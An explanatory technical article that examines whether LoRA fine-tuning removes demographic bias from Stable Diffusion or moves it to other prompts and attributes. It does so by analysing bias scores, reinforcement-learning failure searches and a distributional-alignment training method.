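# Does LoRA fine-tuning remove bias from diffusion models or move the failures elsewhere?

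## Bias scores, LoRA, and what "removed" and "shifted" mean

Text-to-image diffusion models turn a written description into a picture. Researchers who study their biases often work with Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, because anyone can download its weights, inspect them and change them. The prompt "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, race or age, but the picture has to show some version of each, and over many images the results are uneven. A prompt like this one, which names a person but not the attribute under study, is a neutral prompt. Researchers in this area mostly use "bias" to mean the uneven results that neutral prompts produce.

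One way to correct the skew is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Several research groups have tried it and measured less skew afterwards. The skew may be gone or only smaller, but it may also have grown on prompts that nobody tested or in an attribute that nobody measured. The images may even have changed in ways that cause the software to miscount the men and women. To tell these cases apart, we need to know something about how the model makes an image, what LoRA changes and what the usual score measures.

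### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion first uses a text encoder called CLIP to turn the prompt into a list of vectors. It then generates a block of random numbers as the starting noise. At each step, a neural network called the U-Net uses the block and the prompt's vectors to estimate the noise in the block, and the program subtracts part of that estimate. About 20 steps are enough with a fast sampling method. Finally, a decoder turns the cleaned-up block into pixels.

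The block is much smaller than the finished picture. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* because removing noise pixel by pixel is slow and takes a lot of computation. They trained one network to compress images into a small grid of numbers and another, the decoder, to reconstruct them. All the denoising happens in the grid, so the decoder runs only once per image. The prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention. Each location in the half-finished image produces a query, and each prompt vector produces a key and a value. How closely the query matches the key determines how much of that value is added to the location. The word "carpenter" can therefore affect the person's face as well as the workbench.

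A given prompt always produces the same vectors, so when the model and its settings are fixed, only the noise differs from one image to the next. The gender skew of a prompt is therefore the fraction of noise draws that produce a picture of a man, and a single image can't show it. If two versions of a model start from the same noise (paired seeds), a researcher can compare each pair of images to see what changed.

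Image models often, but far from always, exaggerate a skew already in their training data. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, cite a measurement in which the prompt "engineer" gave about 10% women, although women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, compared Stable Diffusion 1.5's images for about 150 occupations with matching pictures from LAION-5B, the web-scraped collection that the model's training images came from. The gender skew was stronger in the generated images for 56% of the occupations, about the same for 22% and weaker for 22%. They also found stereotyped associations in CLIP, and concluded that it is hard to attribute the difference to any one component.

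Newer generators such as FLUX still produce biased images. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports severe gender skew in FLUX for "carpenter" and "judge", and *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2025) found skewed output from FLUX, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

The right repair depends on where the skew enters the pipeline. Smith and colleagues point to all three parts: the text encoder may place "doctor" close to "male", the denoising network may amplify whatever is most common in its training data, and the compression step may discard facial detail that is rare in that data. They cite no measurement for the claim about compression. If it is correct, an adapter on the text encoder could change who appears in the picture but could not restore detail that the decoder cannot draw.

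### What a LoRA adapter changes

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised the method at Microsoft for large language models. A layer in a neural network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights, W₀. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds a second path beside it:

h = W₀x + BAx

Here h is the layer's output. The matrix A reduces the input to a few numbers, and B expands them back to full width. The rank, r, is how many numbers A produces. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The LoRA adapter is the full set of these A and B matrices across all the layers that have them, and training changes only these matrices. Because B starts at zero, BA is also zero at first, so the tuned model (the generator with the adapter) starts out identical to the base model (the generator without it).

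The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 is 768 numbers wide, so a square weight matrix there has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries. A rank-4 adapter for that matrix has 768 × 4 entries in B and 4 × 768 in A, or 6,144 in all, about 1% of the full count. At rank 50 the total is 76,800, about 13%. Research on bias has used both ranks. *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024) used rank 4 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) used rank 50 on the text encoder of version 1.5. A low rank limits how varied the change can be, but not how large. At rank 4, every correction to a layer's output is a mixture of the same four directions, in any amounts.

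LoRA adds BA to W₀ and leaves W₀ itself unchanged, so switching the adapter off restores the base model with all its skew. Some users merge BA into the weights so that the model runs at its original speed, but Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA still recovers W₀. Smith and colleagues write that low-rank adapters and similar edits are effectively "unlearning" stereotypes. Like "removed", that is too strong as a description of what happens to the weights under LoRA.

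The old skew also doesn't have to persist just because W₀ is still inside the model. The images come from the sum of W₀ and the adapter's update, which can behave quite differently from either part. The weights alone therefore can't show whether the bias is gone. A claim of removal can only be about outputs with the adapter switched on, and it has to name the prompts, the attributes and the measure.

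The equation also applies to every input. The layer adds BAx whatever the prompt is about, so an adapter trained only on occupations is equally active when someone asks for a tennis player or a grandmother. Good training can keep its effect small on such prompts, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this. We should expect some change outside the training prompts, and a careful test should measure it.

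### The bias score

To measure skew, researchers generate a batch of images from one prompt and pass them to an attribute classifier, a model that assigns each face to a gender, race or age group. The prompt usually comes from a template, a fixed sentence with one slot. Shen and colleagues used "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person", with 50 occupations kept out of training. They made 60 images per prompt to measure gender, 80 for race, and 160 for the two combined.

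Their bias score for a prompt P is the average gap between groups:

bias(P) = the mean, over all pairs of groups i and j, of |freq(i) − freq(j)|

where freq(i) is group i's share of the images. With two gender groups there is only one pair. If 60 images show 50 men and 10 women, the shares are 0.83 and 0.17, and the score is 0.67. Stable Diffusion 1.5's average over the 50 test occupations was also 0.67, so a split of five to one is a fair picture of how lopsided the base model is on this template. For two groups the score converts back into a share: the larger group has (1 + score) / 2 of the images.

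The worst possible score is lower when there are more than two groups. Shen and colleagues sorted faces into four race groups: Asian, Black, Indian, and a merged group of White, Middle Eastern and Latino. If every image falls into one group, three of the six pairs of groups differ by 1 and the other three by 0, so the worst possible score is 0.50. For the eight combinations of gender and race, it is 0.25.

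| Attribute | Groups | Worst possible score | Base model's average | Share of the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 67% |
| Race | 4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 84% |
| Gender and race combined | 8 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 84% |

Relative to the maximum possible score for each attribute, the bias for race (0.42) is more severe than the bias for gender (0.67), even though its raw score is lower.

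The score also doesn't show which group is overrepresented. It is 0.67 for fifty women and ten men, and the same for fifty men and ten women. An adapter that changed images of carpenters from 95% men to 95% women would leave the score at 0.90, so the group shares need to be reported with it.

A bias score of zero means that groups appear in equal shares. That target is a choice, and other researchers compare images with workforce statistics instead. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers seldom justify their choice of target, and that a model can reach 50/50 while serving one group worse, for example with poorer images.

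### How opposite skews cancel

Suppose that "carpenter" gives 90% men and "nurse" gives 10% men. The average share of men over the two prompts is 50%, which looks balanced. If we instead score each prompt first and then average over the same images, both prompts have a gap of 0.8, so the average score is 0.8.

This happens with real prompt sets, such as Friedrich and colleagues' list of 150 occupations, of which 86 leaned male and 64 leaned female. The overall average was within four percentage points of an even split, the margin they had chosen to treat as fair, but the typical occupation on either side was well outside that margin.

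It can also hide a successful correction. Plitsis and colleagues ran the test prompts of Shen and colleagues through the base model and through a version with LoRA on its text encoder. The base model's images were 53% male and the tuned model's were 49%. This overall share barely changed, but the results for single occupations changed a lot. In Shen and colleagues' own results for an adapter trained on gender and race together, the gender score for "electrical and electronics repairer" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Plitsis and colleagues therefore attribute the base model's balance to biases cancelling out, and the tuned model's to "actual debiasing" on prompts of that kind. Scores for individual prompts are needed to support that reading.

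Averaging the scores themselves is safer because gaps cannot cancel out, but the mean over 50 occupations can still fall steeply while bias gets worse in a few of them.

### Telling the outcomes apart

One adapter can produce several of the following outcomes at once, on different prompts or for different attributes.

Removal means that the tuned model's shares lie within a stated margin of the target on every prompt and attribute that the claim covers. The margin is needed because a finite batch of images almost never splits exactly evenly. Smith and colleagues observe that without a stated margin, any narrowing of the gap can be mistaken for fairness. Friedrich and colleagues' margin of four points corresponds to a gender score of at most 0.08. The electrical repairer prompt comes close, moving from about 92% of one gender to about 55%. That is just outside the margin, though an evenly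 balanced generator would often produce such a split by chance in a small batch. A split that stays inside the margin as the number of images grows, including when the prompt describes the same occupation in other words, would confirm removal.

Residual bias is skew that remains in the tuned model and is no larger than it was in the base model. Sagar and colleagues' prompts produced 1.65 men for every woman before fine-tuning and 1.16 after, or about 62% and 54% men. The remaining skew counts as residual bias if the standard is exact equality, but it falls within Friedrich and colleagues' margin, so the label depends partly on a tolerance chosen before the test. The ratio also pools many prompts, so opposite skews could cancel out. Residual bias appears as a lean in the base model's direction that persists with more images.

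Finding bias on new prompts after LoRA fine-tuning does not show that the bias moved there, because the base model may have been biased on those prompts too. Plitsis and colleagues used an automated search to find neutral prompts on which the LoRA-tuned model still produced 76% men. The same kind of search on the base model found prompts that gave 91%. The search produced different prompts for each model, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Testing whether bias moved requires running identical prompts through both models.

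To show displacement to other prompts, such a comparison would have to find more skew in the tuned model than in the base model on some prompt outside the set that improved. For example, "carpenter" might become balanced while "librarian" goes from 50% women to 75%, raising its score from 0 to 0.5. Shen and colleagues' published examples include a smaller rise, with the gender score for "cardiologist" going from 0 to 0.10, or from an even split to roughly 55 to 45. In a single batch, a change that small could be chance. It would count as displacement if it recurred with fresh starting noise, using paired seeds for the two models.

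Sagar and colleagues' formal definition of success allows fine-tuning to move failures elsewhere. They define a failure mode as a combination of prompt elements, such as a personal attribute, a profession and a place, on which the model scores badly by a stated criterion. A user picks the set of combinations to repair, and failures count as "reduced" if the expected gap between the desired score and the model's score on that set is smaller after fine-tuning. Combinations outside the set do not count, so an adapter could meet the definition while making the model worse on all of them. Sagar and colleagues warn that another, less interesting failure mode might increase.

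Displacement to other attributes happens within the same prompt. When Shen and colleagues trained an adapter to balance race alone, the average race score dropped from 0.42 to 0.12, while the average gender score rose from 0.67 to 0.74. A rise like this could be evidence of displacement, but gender scores vary so much between occupations that it is only suggestive. The other attribute can also be in the background. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows images for the prompt "face of successful man with his house" in which two earlier correction methods, neither of them a LoRA adapter, changed the house along with the man's race. If the houses became consistently poorer for one group, the correction would have moved a stereotype from the face to the background. To detect this, researchers have to label the corrected images for attributes that the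 training did not target, and compare them with the base model's images from the same noise.

The last possibility is that the score improves but the images do not. This kind of training rewards any change that moves the classifier's output in the right direction, and that can include changes a person would not notice. Shen and colleagues ran into this problem when they put the adapter on the U-Net. The gender score fell to 0.22, practically the same as the 0.23 they got with the text encoder, but some faces that the classifier counted as one gender looked to the lead author like the other. Testing more images and prompts would not expose this error, because the classifier would keep making it. Human labels would expose it if the labelers did not know which model made each image. If the human count stays near the base model's while the classifier's count moves towards an even split, fine-tuning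 has changed the classifier's output but not the gender balance that people see.

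## The failure-search experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The claim that fine-tuning moves an image generator's failures originated with Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) at Arizona State University. In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, they trained a program to look for inputs on which a model does badly, fine-tuned the model on the worst of them, and searched again. They tested image classifiers, text summarizers and Stable Diffusion 1.4, and each time a different failure ranked first in the second search. Later in 2024, Sagar and colleagues published a workshop paper on Stable Diffusion alone, which added more search algorithms and an automatic judge.

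Shifting the failures was partly the group's goal. They assumed that any large model will fail somewhere, and wanted the failures to occur on rare inputs. Their example is an object detector in a self-driving car that fails equally often in rain and in snow. If the car will drive in a tropical city, engineers can repair the rain failures and ignore the snow failures.

### How the search works

For Stable Diffusion, the researchers wrote 21 base prompts. Each describes an activity and has slots for an attribute (unique, distinctive or cool), a profession (scientist, artist or professor) and a place (corporate office, research center or classroom). With 27 ways to fill the slots, there are 567 possible prompts. One prompt describes a unique scientist brainstorming new ideas in a corporate office. Some combinations are odd, such as a cool artist cooking in a gourmet kitchen in a classroom.

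The search program is a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning). At each step it receives a base prompt and picks one of the 27 combinations. Stable Diffusion draws the image, and the reward is a score for that image, which should be higher for worse failures. From these rewards the DQN learns Q(s, a), the expected reward for putting combination a into base prompt s. It picks either the combination with the highest value or one at random. The share of random picks started at 100% and fell to 60% by the end of training.

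Sagar and colleagues then convert the values into "failure probabilities":

P(aᵢ | s) = exp(Q(s, aᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(Q(s, aⱼ))

The sum runs over all combinations, so the probabilities for one base prompt add up to 1. The researchers average the probabilities for each combination and plot the averages on a three-dimensional grid with one axis per slot, which they call the failure landscape. A person inspects the landscape and sample images from its highest points, then decides which failure to repair.

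### What the reward measures

In the main version of the experiment, people scored the images for bias (in gender, skin tone and so on) and for quality, both on a scale up to 10. The researchers collected 1,000 of these pairs of scores over 100 training episodes. The reward is the average of bias × quality.

The reward is the bias score multiplied by the quality score, so it can't show which of them changed. Because 10 is the highest quality, a sharp picture gets a higher reward than a blurry one with the same bias, although the researchers wanted to find the worst image quality. If fine-tuning lowers a prompt's average bias score from 6 to 4 and raises quality from 5 to 8, the reward rises from 30 to 32. The search then reports a slightly worse failure, even though the images became less biased and higher in quality.

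The bias score is also flawed because the raters judged single images. A rater who sees one image of a male scientist can't know whether the next five images will show women.

The researchers also tried a cheaper reward that needs no people. It uses CLIP to measure how poorly the image matches the prompt:

reward = 100 × (1 − cosine similarity of prompt and image)

This score has almost nothing to do with demographic bias. An image of a male scientist matches the word "scientist" as well as an image of a female one does, so a generator that drew only men could score perfectly. Yet the DQN learned similar behavior from both rewards, and Sagar and colleagues concluded that CLIP is an effective stand-in for human feedback. The behavior may instead have been similar because the human scores also mostly tracked picture quality. The sequel went further in this direction by using the language model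 GPT-4o to provide the reward, with instructions to rate how inaccurate the image was for its text.

The search also seems to have missed the most gender-skewed prompts. Before fine-tuning, the images for the prompts that the researchers chose to repair were about 62% male, which is a gender bias score of 0.25. The average score on Shen and colleagues' test occupations was 0.67. The comparison is rough, because the models and prompts differ and the 62% is pooled across many prompts, but the "worst failure" looks mild as gender bias.

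### The repair and its results

The researchers put the combination with the largest mismatch, as measured by CLIP, into every base prompt. They generated training images from these prompts with DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, adding "male" or "female" so that both genders appeared equally often. They then trained a LoRA adapter on the images for four epochs (passes through the data). The sequel describes a rank-4 adapter trained for ten epochs.

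Two details of the training could affect results on other prompts. The researchers labeled the subject "unique artist" and used example images from prompts about a unique artist in a research center, whereas the failure that the paper reports repairing is "distinct, artist, research center". They also used no regularization images, which are ordinary pictures of a broader class, such as people in general, that trainers often mix in to keep the model from changing where it shouldn't. Without them, nothing in the training data discouraged changes to images of scientists and professors as well.

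After fine-tuning, the ratio of men to women fell from 1.65 to 1.16. Images where poor quality or something covering the face made it hard for a person to tell the gender became 43% less common. Sagar and colleagues also report better overall image quality. The top failure the DQN found changed from "distinct, artist, research center" before tuning to "distinct, scientist, corporate office" after.

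The sequel reports the same 1.65, 1.16 and 43%, although its reward and training settings differ. Two independent experiments would be very unlikely to agree that closely, so the figures are best counted as one result.

The result is modest, and it would take about 250 images of clear gender from each model to be reasonably sure that a drop from 62% to 54% men isn't chance. The fall in unclear images also makes the ratio harder to interpret. If 20 of every 100 images from the base model were unclear, the other 80 might show 50 men and 30 women. A 43% drop would leave about 11 unclear images, and a ratio of 1.16 among the remaining 89 would mean roughly 48 men and 41 women, so the number of men would barely change. Nearly all of the improvement could then come from images that used to be too poor to classify and now show women. The tuned model's output would still be more balanced for its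 users, but the adapter would have made people clearer without much changing how often the model generates a man. Comparing images generated from the same seeds by both models would show whether this happened.

### Why a new peak need not be a new failure

Sagar and colleagues recommend repeating the cycle until the remaining failures are acceptable, because "another less-interesting failure mode might increase" after a repair. Because of how they calculate the landscape, the moved peak doesn't show such an increase, even though it looks like one.

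The failure probabilities add up to 1, so one combination's probability can fall only if others rise. The table shows a made-up example with three combinations, in which fine-tuning repairs the first and does not affect the other two.

| Combination | Q before | Probability before | Q after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist, research center | 3 | 67% | 1 | 21% |
| Scientist, corporate office | 2 | 24% | 2 | 58% |
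| Professor, classroom | 1 | 9% | 1 | 21% |

The scientist becomes the new peak and its probability more than doubles, although the generator draws scientists exactly as before. If fine-tuning had lowered all three values by the same amount, the probabilities wouldn't have changed. A landscape like this can rank failures within one model, but it can't show whether a failure is worse in the tuned model than in the base model.

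For that we need the heights of the peaks on an absolute scale. In the image-classifier experiments, Sagar and colleagues describe the new peaks as lower than the original ones, as we would expect from a successful repair. For Stable Diffusion, they report where the new peak is but don't compare its height with the original's. The sequel plots the average reward for each combination instead of a probability, so its heights could be compared between models, as long as the judge scores both models in the same way.

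The researchers also measured how far the whole landscape moved, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into another. For Stable Diffusion it was 0.00134. The distance would be the same for an improvement and an equally large deterioration. It is also small. The researchers found a distance of 0.0011 between human rewards and CLIP rewards, which they called a close match. If the two distances are on the same scale, fine-tuning changed the landscape only slightly more than replacing human rewards with CLIP rewards did.

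The strongest hint of a real increase comes from AlexNet, an old and fairly inaccurate image classifier. The total reward that the DQN collected went up after the researchers fine-tuned the classifier. They attribute this to AlexNet having so many failures that repairing one makes little difference overall. They retrained only the last layer and did not use LoRA, so the result is weak evidence about Stable Diffusion. It does suggest that a model can be worse after repair, as measured by the DQN's reward.

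The paper's definition of "reduced failures" would also miss such an increase, since it covers only the combinations that the user chose to repair. The shift doesn't clearly serve the paper's goal of moving failures to unlikely requests either, because people probably ask for a scientist in a corporate office at least as often as for an artist in a research center.

### Would the peak move without fine-tuning?

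Between the first search and the second, an adapter was added to the generator and the DQN started learning again from scratch. To separate the effects of these two changes, one could search the unchanged base model twice, restarting the DQN each time, and check whether the peak moves. Neither paper reports doing this.

There are good reasons to think the reported peak might move. A DQN that gets a few high rewards for one combination early on will choose it more often, and so learn more about it than about the others. In the first paper, the DQN's choices on Stable Diffusion had an entropy, which measures how evenly they were spread, of 3.65, against 4.32 for random search. An agent that chose one particular combination in 40% of its steps and otherwise picked at random from all 27 would score about 3.7. The reported peak could therefore be little more than one repeatedly chosen combination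 on top of random picks.

The sequel compares DQN with two other reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. Both learn a probability for each combination and sample combinations accordingly, so they tend to explore more widely.

| Algorithm | Entropy | Highest count for one combination | Total reward | Top failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1.67 | 812 | 362,130 | visionary mathematician, research center |
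| PPO | 5.95 | 26 | 444,624 | visionary entrepreneur, think tank |
| A2C | 5.60 | 47 | 437,238 | dynamic mathematician, research center |

The sequel gives the top failures as index numbers. The words in the last column come from matching those numbers to the shorter of its two word lists, which has four words per slot. That list allows 64 combinations, so the maximum entropy is 6 bits. If this is the right list, PPO chose almost evenly among all 64, while the DQN's choices were about as concentrated as if it had chosen evenly among only three.

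All three algorithms searched Stable Diffusion 1.4, and each ranked a different combination highest, so changing the algorithm was enough to move the peak. Sagar and colleagues also write that finding several distinct failures with a DQN may take "several independent runs", which implies that separate runs on one model can find different failures. If three combinations are nearly tied and each run settles on one of them by chance, a second run will move the peak two times out of three.

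The DQN also collected about 19% less total reward than PPO. If both ran for the same number of steps and PPO chose almost evenly among the combinations, then the combination the DQN chose most often was a less serious failure than the average one. In that case, how often an agent chooses a combination is poor evidence of where the generator does worst.

This caveat applies most directly to the follow-up paper. The reported move from artist to scientist comes from the first paper, where the DQN spread its choices more widely. But that search also ranked only 27 combinations using a noisy reward, and the researchers don't estimate how much the ranking varies between runs.

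Searches in neighboring fields have the same problem. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes a program that learns to ask questions that image-interpreting models get wrong. It found 126 failures, against 109 for the best alternative method, and it found some kinds only late in training, after it had exploited the basic ones. The failures such a search finds therefore depend on when it stops, even if the model under test stays the same.

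The Arizona State group changed its method when it turned to robots. In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) chose PPO for its wider exploration and subtracted reward when the agent kept repeating a choice, so that the search wouldn't stall on a few failures. They also tested how much fine-tuning on selected failures improved a robot policy for lifting an object. The policy was 67.9% accurate before fine-tuning. Training on one failure raised this to 71.3%, on four failures to 80.0%, and on the failures the search ranked highest to 92.8%. Repairing one failure helped a little but left most of the others in place. An average like this could hide a few conditions that got worse, but it shows no sign that gains in one place were offset by equal losses elsewhere.

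### Mapping failures without an agent

Testing combinations systematically against a fixed standard is one way to avoid the agent's habits. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *FailureAtlas*, using 758 things to draw and 437 attributes such as colors, materials and actions. They generated 25 images for each combination, and a model that reads both images and text answered multiple-choice questions about them. A combination counts as a failure if fewer than 80% of the answers match the prompt. Each combination is therefore judged independently of the others, unlike in the landscape, where the probabilities add up to 1.

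Of the 439,467 combinations tested, 247,430 (56%) failed. These were failures to follow the prompt, such as drawing a clock in the wrong color, and have nothing to do with gender or race. But they matter for interpreting the moved peak, because in a generator with this many failures, removing the worst one will always leave another as the worst.

Failure totals can mislead in before-and-after comparisons because, to save time, the search skips longer combinations once a shorter one has failed. If the model can't draw a dog, for example, the search doesn't test a jumping dog. A better model fails fewer of the short combinations, so the search tests more of the longer ones and can find more failures. The newer SDXL Turbo had 439,942 failures, far more than Stable Diffusion 1.5, although its failure rate was lower, at 42%. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the totals for this reason.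 The search could likewise list new failures for a repaired model on combinations that the base model would also have failed but was never tested on.

The experiments did not include fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 and repeating the search. Of the later searches, the one by Plitsis and colleagues comes closest to this, because they looked for demographic skew in both a base model and a LoRA-tuned version, though on different prompts.

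## Training a text-encoder adapter towards a balanced distribution

The LoRA-tuned model that Plitsis and colleagues searched comes from Shen and colleagues, who posted their method in 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Newer bias corrections exist, but researchers still test this one and compare their own methods with it.

Shen and colleagues' adapter learns from the model's own output, whereas the Arizona State adapter learned from pictures made by another generator. The model generates a batch of images, a classifier assigns the faces to groups, and training adjusts the adapter so that later batches come closer to a chosen split. This is difficult because the skew is a property of the whole batch, but training needs a target for each image.

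### Deciding which faces should change

The core of the method is the distributional alignment loss, which assigns each face a target group based on the rest of the batch. All the images in a batch come from one prompt, so opposite skews from different prompts can't cancel out.

Suppose that a prompt for a carpenter produces six faces and the classifier counts five as male. The target is 50% men and 50% women. One could simply demand three women, but a perfectly fair generator wouldn't produce exactly three in every batch of six. Shen and colleagues instead draw six target genders at random, as if by flipping a fair coin six times, and match them to the faces as cheaply as possible:

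σ* = the ordering σ that minimizes Σᵢ |p⁽ⁱ⁾ − u^(σᵢ)|

Here p⁽ⁱ⁾ is the classifier's list of probabilities for face i, and u^(σᵢ) is the target matched to it, with 1 for the target group and 0 for the other. Choosing the matching is an optimal transport problem. With two groups, if the coin flips produce two female targets, those targets go to the two faces that the classifier already rates most likely to be female.

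The method then averages over all possible draws. Face F in the table below, the one the classifier counts as female, gets a female target unless all six flips come up male, so its chance is 63/64. Face E gets a female target if at least two flips come up female, so its chance is 57/64.

| Face | Classifier's probability of male | Chance of a female target | Target | Confidence in the target | Used in training |
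|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 2% | Male | 98% | Yes |
| B | 97% | 11% | Male | 89% | Yes |
| C | 95% | 34% | Male | 66% | No |
| D | 90% | 66% | Female | 66% | No |
| E | 70% | 89% | Female | 89% | Yes |
| F | 10% | 98% | Female | 98% | Yes |

For gender, the researchers ignore any target with a confidence below 80%, so faces C and D drop out. The loss for each remaining face is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the face's target. It is 1.20 for face E and at most 0.11 for each of the others. Almost all the pressure to change therefore falls on face E, the male face that is easiest to turn into a female one.

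If the training succeeds, the batch has two women and four men. Running the procedure again would not push any other face to change, because a fair generator often produces a split of two to four. Larger batches make the loss stricter. The actual gender training uses 24 images per batch, and the loss stops pushing faces to switch once there are at least ten of each gender. But a generator that averages ten women per batch (42%) will often produce batches with fewer than ten women and rarely ones with fewer than ten men, so on average the loss still pushes it towards an even split.

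The adapter also can't change face E alone, because it is attached to the text encoder, which produces the same vectors for every image of a given prompt. To make face E female, training has to move the vectors for the carpenter prompt, and that affects all six images. If the vectors move too far, faces A and B start to look female too, and training towards their male targets moves the vectors back. Training has to find vectors that produce a man from some starting noise and a woman from other starting noise.

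### Protecting the rest of the picture

An adapter trained only on this loss could satisfy it by replacing the carpenter with an unrelated portrait of a woman. To prevent that, Shen and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the base model and have it generate an image from the same prompt and the same starting noise. A second loss penalizes differences between the two images. It measures them with CLIP and with DINOv2, a network that learned to represent images without any text:

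L_img = the average over the batch of (1 − CLIP similarity) + (1 − DINO similarity)

The penalty is weaker where the image is supposed to change. In the gender training, its weight is 8 if the base model's image already shows the target gender. If it shows the other gender, the weight is 1.6 for the area outside the face and 0.32 for the face. The penalty for changing a face that should switch gender is therefore 25 times smaller than for an equally large change to a face that shouldn't. The corresponding weights in the race training are 6, 3.6 and 1.08, so the gap between the two kinds of face is smaller.

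A third loss keeps the faces realistic. It compares each generated face with the most similar one in a collection of real photographs, and penalizes the distance between them. The photographs come from CelebA, a dataset of celebrities, or from FairFace, a dataset built to cover race groups more evenly. The total is a weighted sum:

L = L_align + λ_img L_img + λ_face L_face

If an image contains several faces, the method uses the largest one. If the detector finds no face, only the content loss applies, so the image gets no demographic correction.

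The researchers warn that CLIP and DINO can have biases of their own. This matters because the content loss rewards similarity to the base model's picture, so it may preserve some stereotypes in the clothes or setting while the face changes.

### Why the exact gradient fails

Training reduces the loss using its gradient, which measures how a small change in each adapter weight would affect the loss. The prompt's vectors enter the U-Net at every denoising step, so changing a weight changes every noise estimate. Each changed estimate also alters the partly denoised image used in the next step.

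Let ε⁽ᵗ⁾ be the U-Net's noise estimate at step t. The steps count down from T, where the block is pure noise, to 1. If θ stands for the trained weights and z₀ for the finished block, the exact gradient is

dz₀/dθ = −Σₜ Aₜ Bₜ ∂ε⁽ᵗ⁾/∂θ

Aₜ is a fixed number that depends on the amount of noise at that step. Bₜ describes how a change made at step t grows or shrinks on its way through the remaining steps. It is a product with one factor for each of them:

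Bₜ = the product, over s from 1 to t − 1, of (I − kₛ ∂ε⁽ˢ⁾/∂zₛ)

where I is the identity matrix and kₛ is another fixed number. The last step has no steps after it, so B₁ is just I. For the earliest steps, the product is long and can grow exponentially. If each of 19 remaining steps enlarged a change by half, the earliest step would count about 2,200 times as much as the last one. The gradient would then depend almost entirely on the steps at which the image is still mostly noise. It would also vary wildly between images, because the product multiplies together the quirks of many steps.

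Shen and colleagues checked this on a simpler task, in which they trained a few prompt vectors to make the model reproduce one fixed image. With the exact gradient, the loss hadn't fallen after 1,000 iterations. It fell once they replaced every Bₜ with I, and training became more stable when they also set every Aₜ to 1. The adjusted gradient that they use for debiasing does both:

(dz₀/dθ) adjusted = −Σₜ ∂ε⁽ᵗ⁾/∂θ

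This takes only a small change to the code. Before each call to the U-Net, the program marks the partly denoised image as a fixed input, so the gradient can't flow back through it. It also rescales the gradient at each step. Neither operation changes the generated images.

The adjusted gradient is no longer the true slope of the loss, because it ignores how a change at an early step alters what the later steps receive. It is justified mainly by the fact that it works, and other groups have also found that the unadjusted gradient can explode. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained LoRA adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for goals such as better image quality. An existing method that trains every denoising step failed until they blocked the gradient at the U-Net's input. Without the block, the size of the gradient climbed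 rapidly once they trained 15 steps or more. Shen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *ADT*, found that the gradient can still explode when only the U-Net path is blocked, because the fixed numbers from the noise schedule multiply together. They removed that growth too, which has much the same effect as setting Aₜ to 1.

Another solution is to backpropagate through fewer sampling steps. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) reports faster training and better results from using only the last few steps. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023) varies the number of steps at random, because using all of them made the model's images nearly identical within two passes through the data. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) trains a video generator by backpropagating through only its last four steps, and acknowledges that this gives a biased estimate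 of the full gradient.

Shen and colleagues' adjustment keeps a contribution from every step, which could matter for gender. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, only the method that trained evenly spaced steps across the whole process learned to make images symmetrical, which is a property of the overall layout. If the early steps also largely determine whether an image shows a man or a woman, training only the last steps would mostly change surface detail. However, none of these comparisons measured gender.

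### The training runs and their scores

Shen and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, training a rank-50 adapter on the text encoder and leaving the U-Net unchanged. They used 1,000 occupations for training, 10 for validation and 50 for testing. The test occupations range from senator and violinist to fence erector and roustabout, and all appear in the same template as the training occupations.

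Training the gender adapter took 10,000 iterations with 24 generated images each, or about 240,000 images, and ran for about 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The race adapter and the joint adapter for gender and race took about as long. The researchers varied the number of denoising steps between 19 and 23 so that the adapter wouldn't depend on one particular number. They saved the adapter every 200 iterations and reported the best version. For testing, they trained new classifiers so that the adapter couldn't score well just by exploiting a quirk of the classifier used in training.

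The table gives the average bias scores on the 50 test occupations. The last column shows the average score a perfectly balanced generator would get from the same number of images.

| Attribute | Base model | Adapter for this attribute alone | Adapter for gender and race together | Perfectly balanced generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.16 | about 0.10 |
| Race | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.09 | about 0.06 |
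| Gender and race combined | 0.21 | not applicable | 0.06 | about 0.03 |

These are large reductions. A gender score of 0.23 corresponds to a split of about 62 to 38. The standard deviation of the gender score also fell, from 0.29 to 0.16, so the occupations became more alike in their gender balance.

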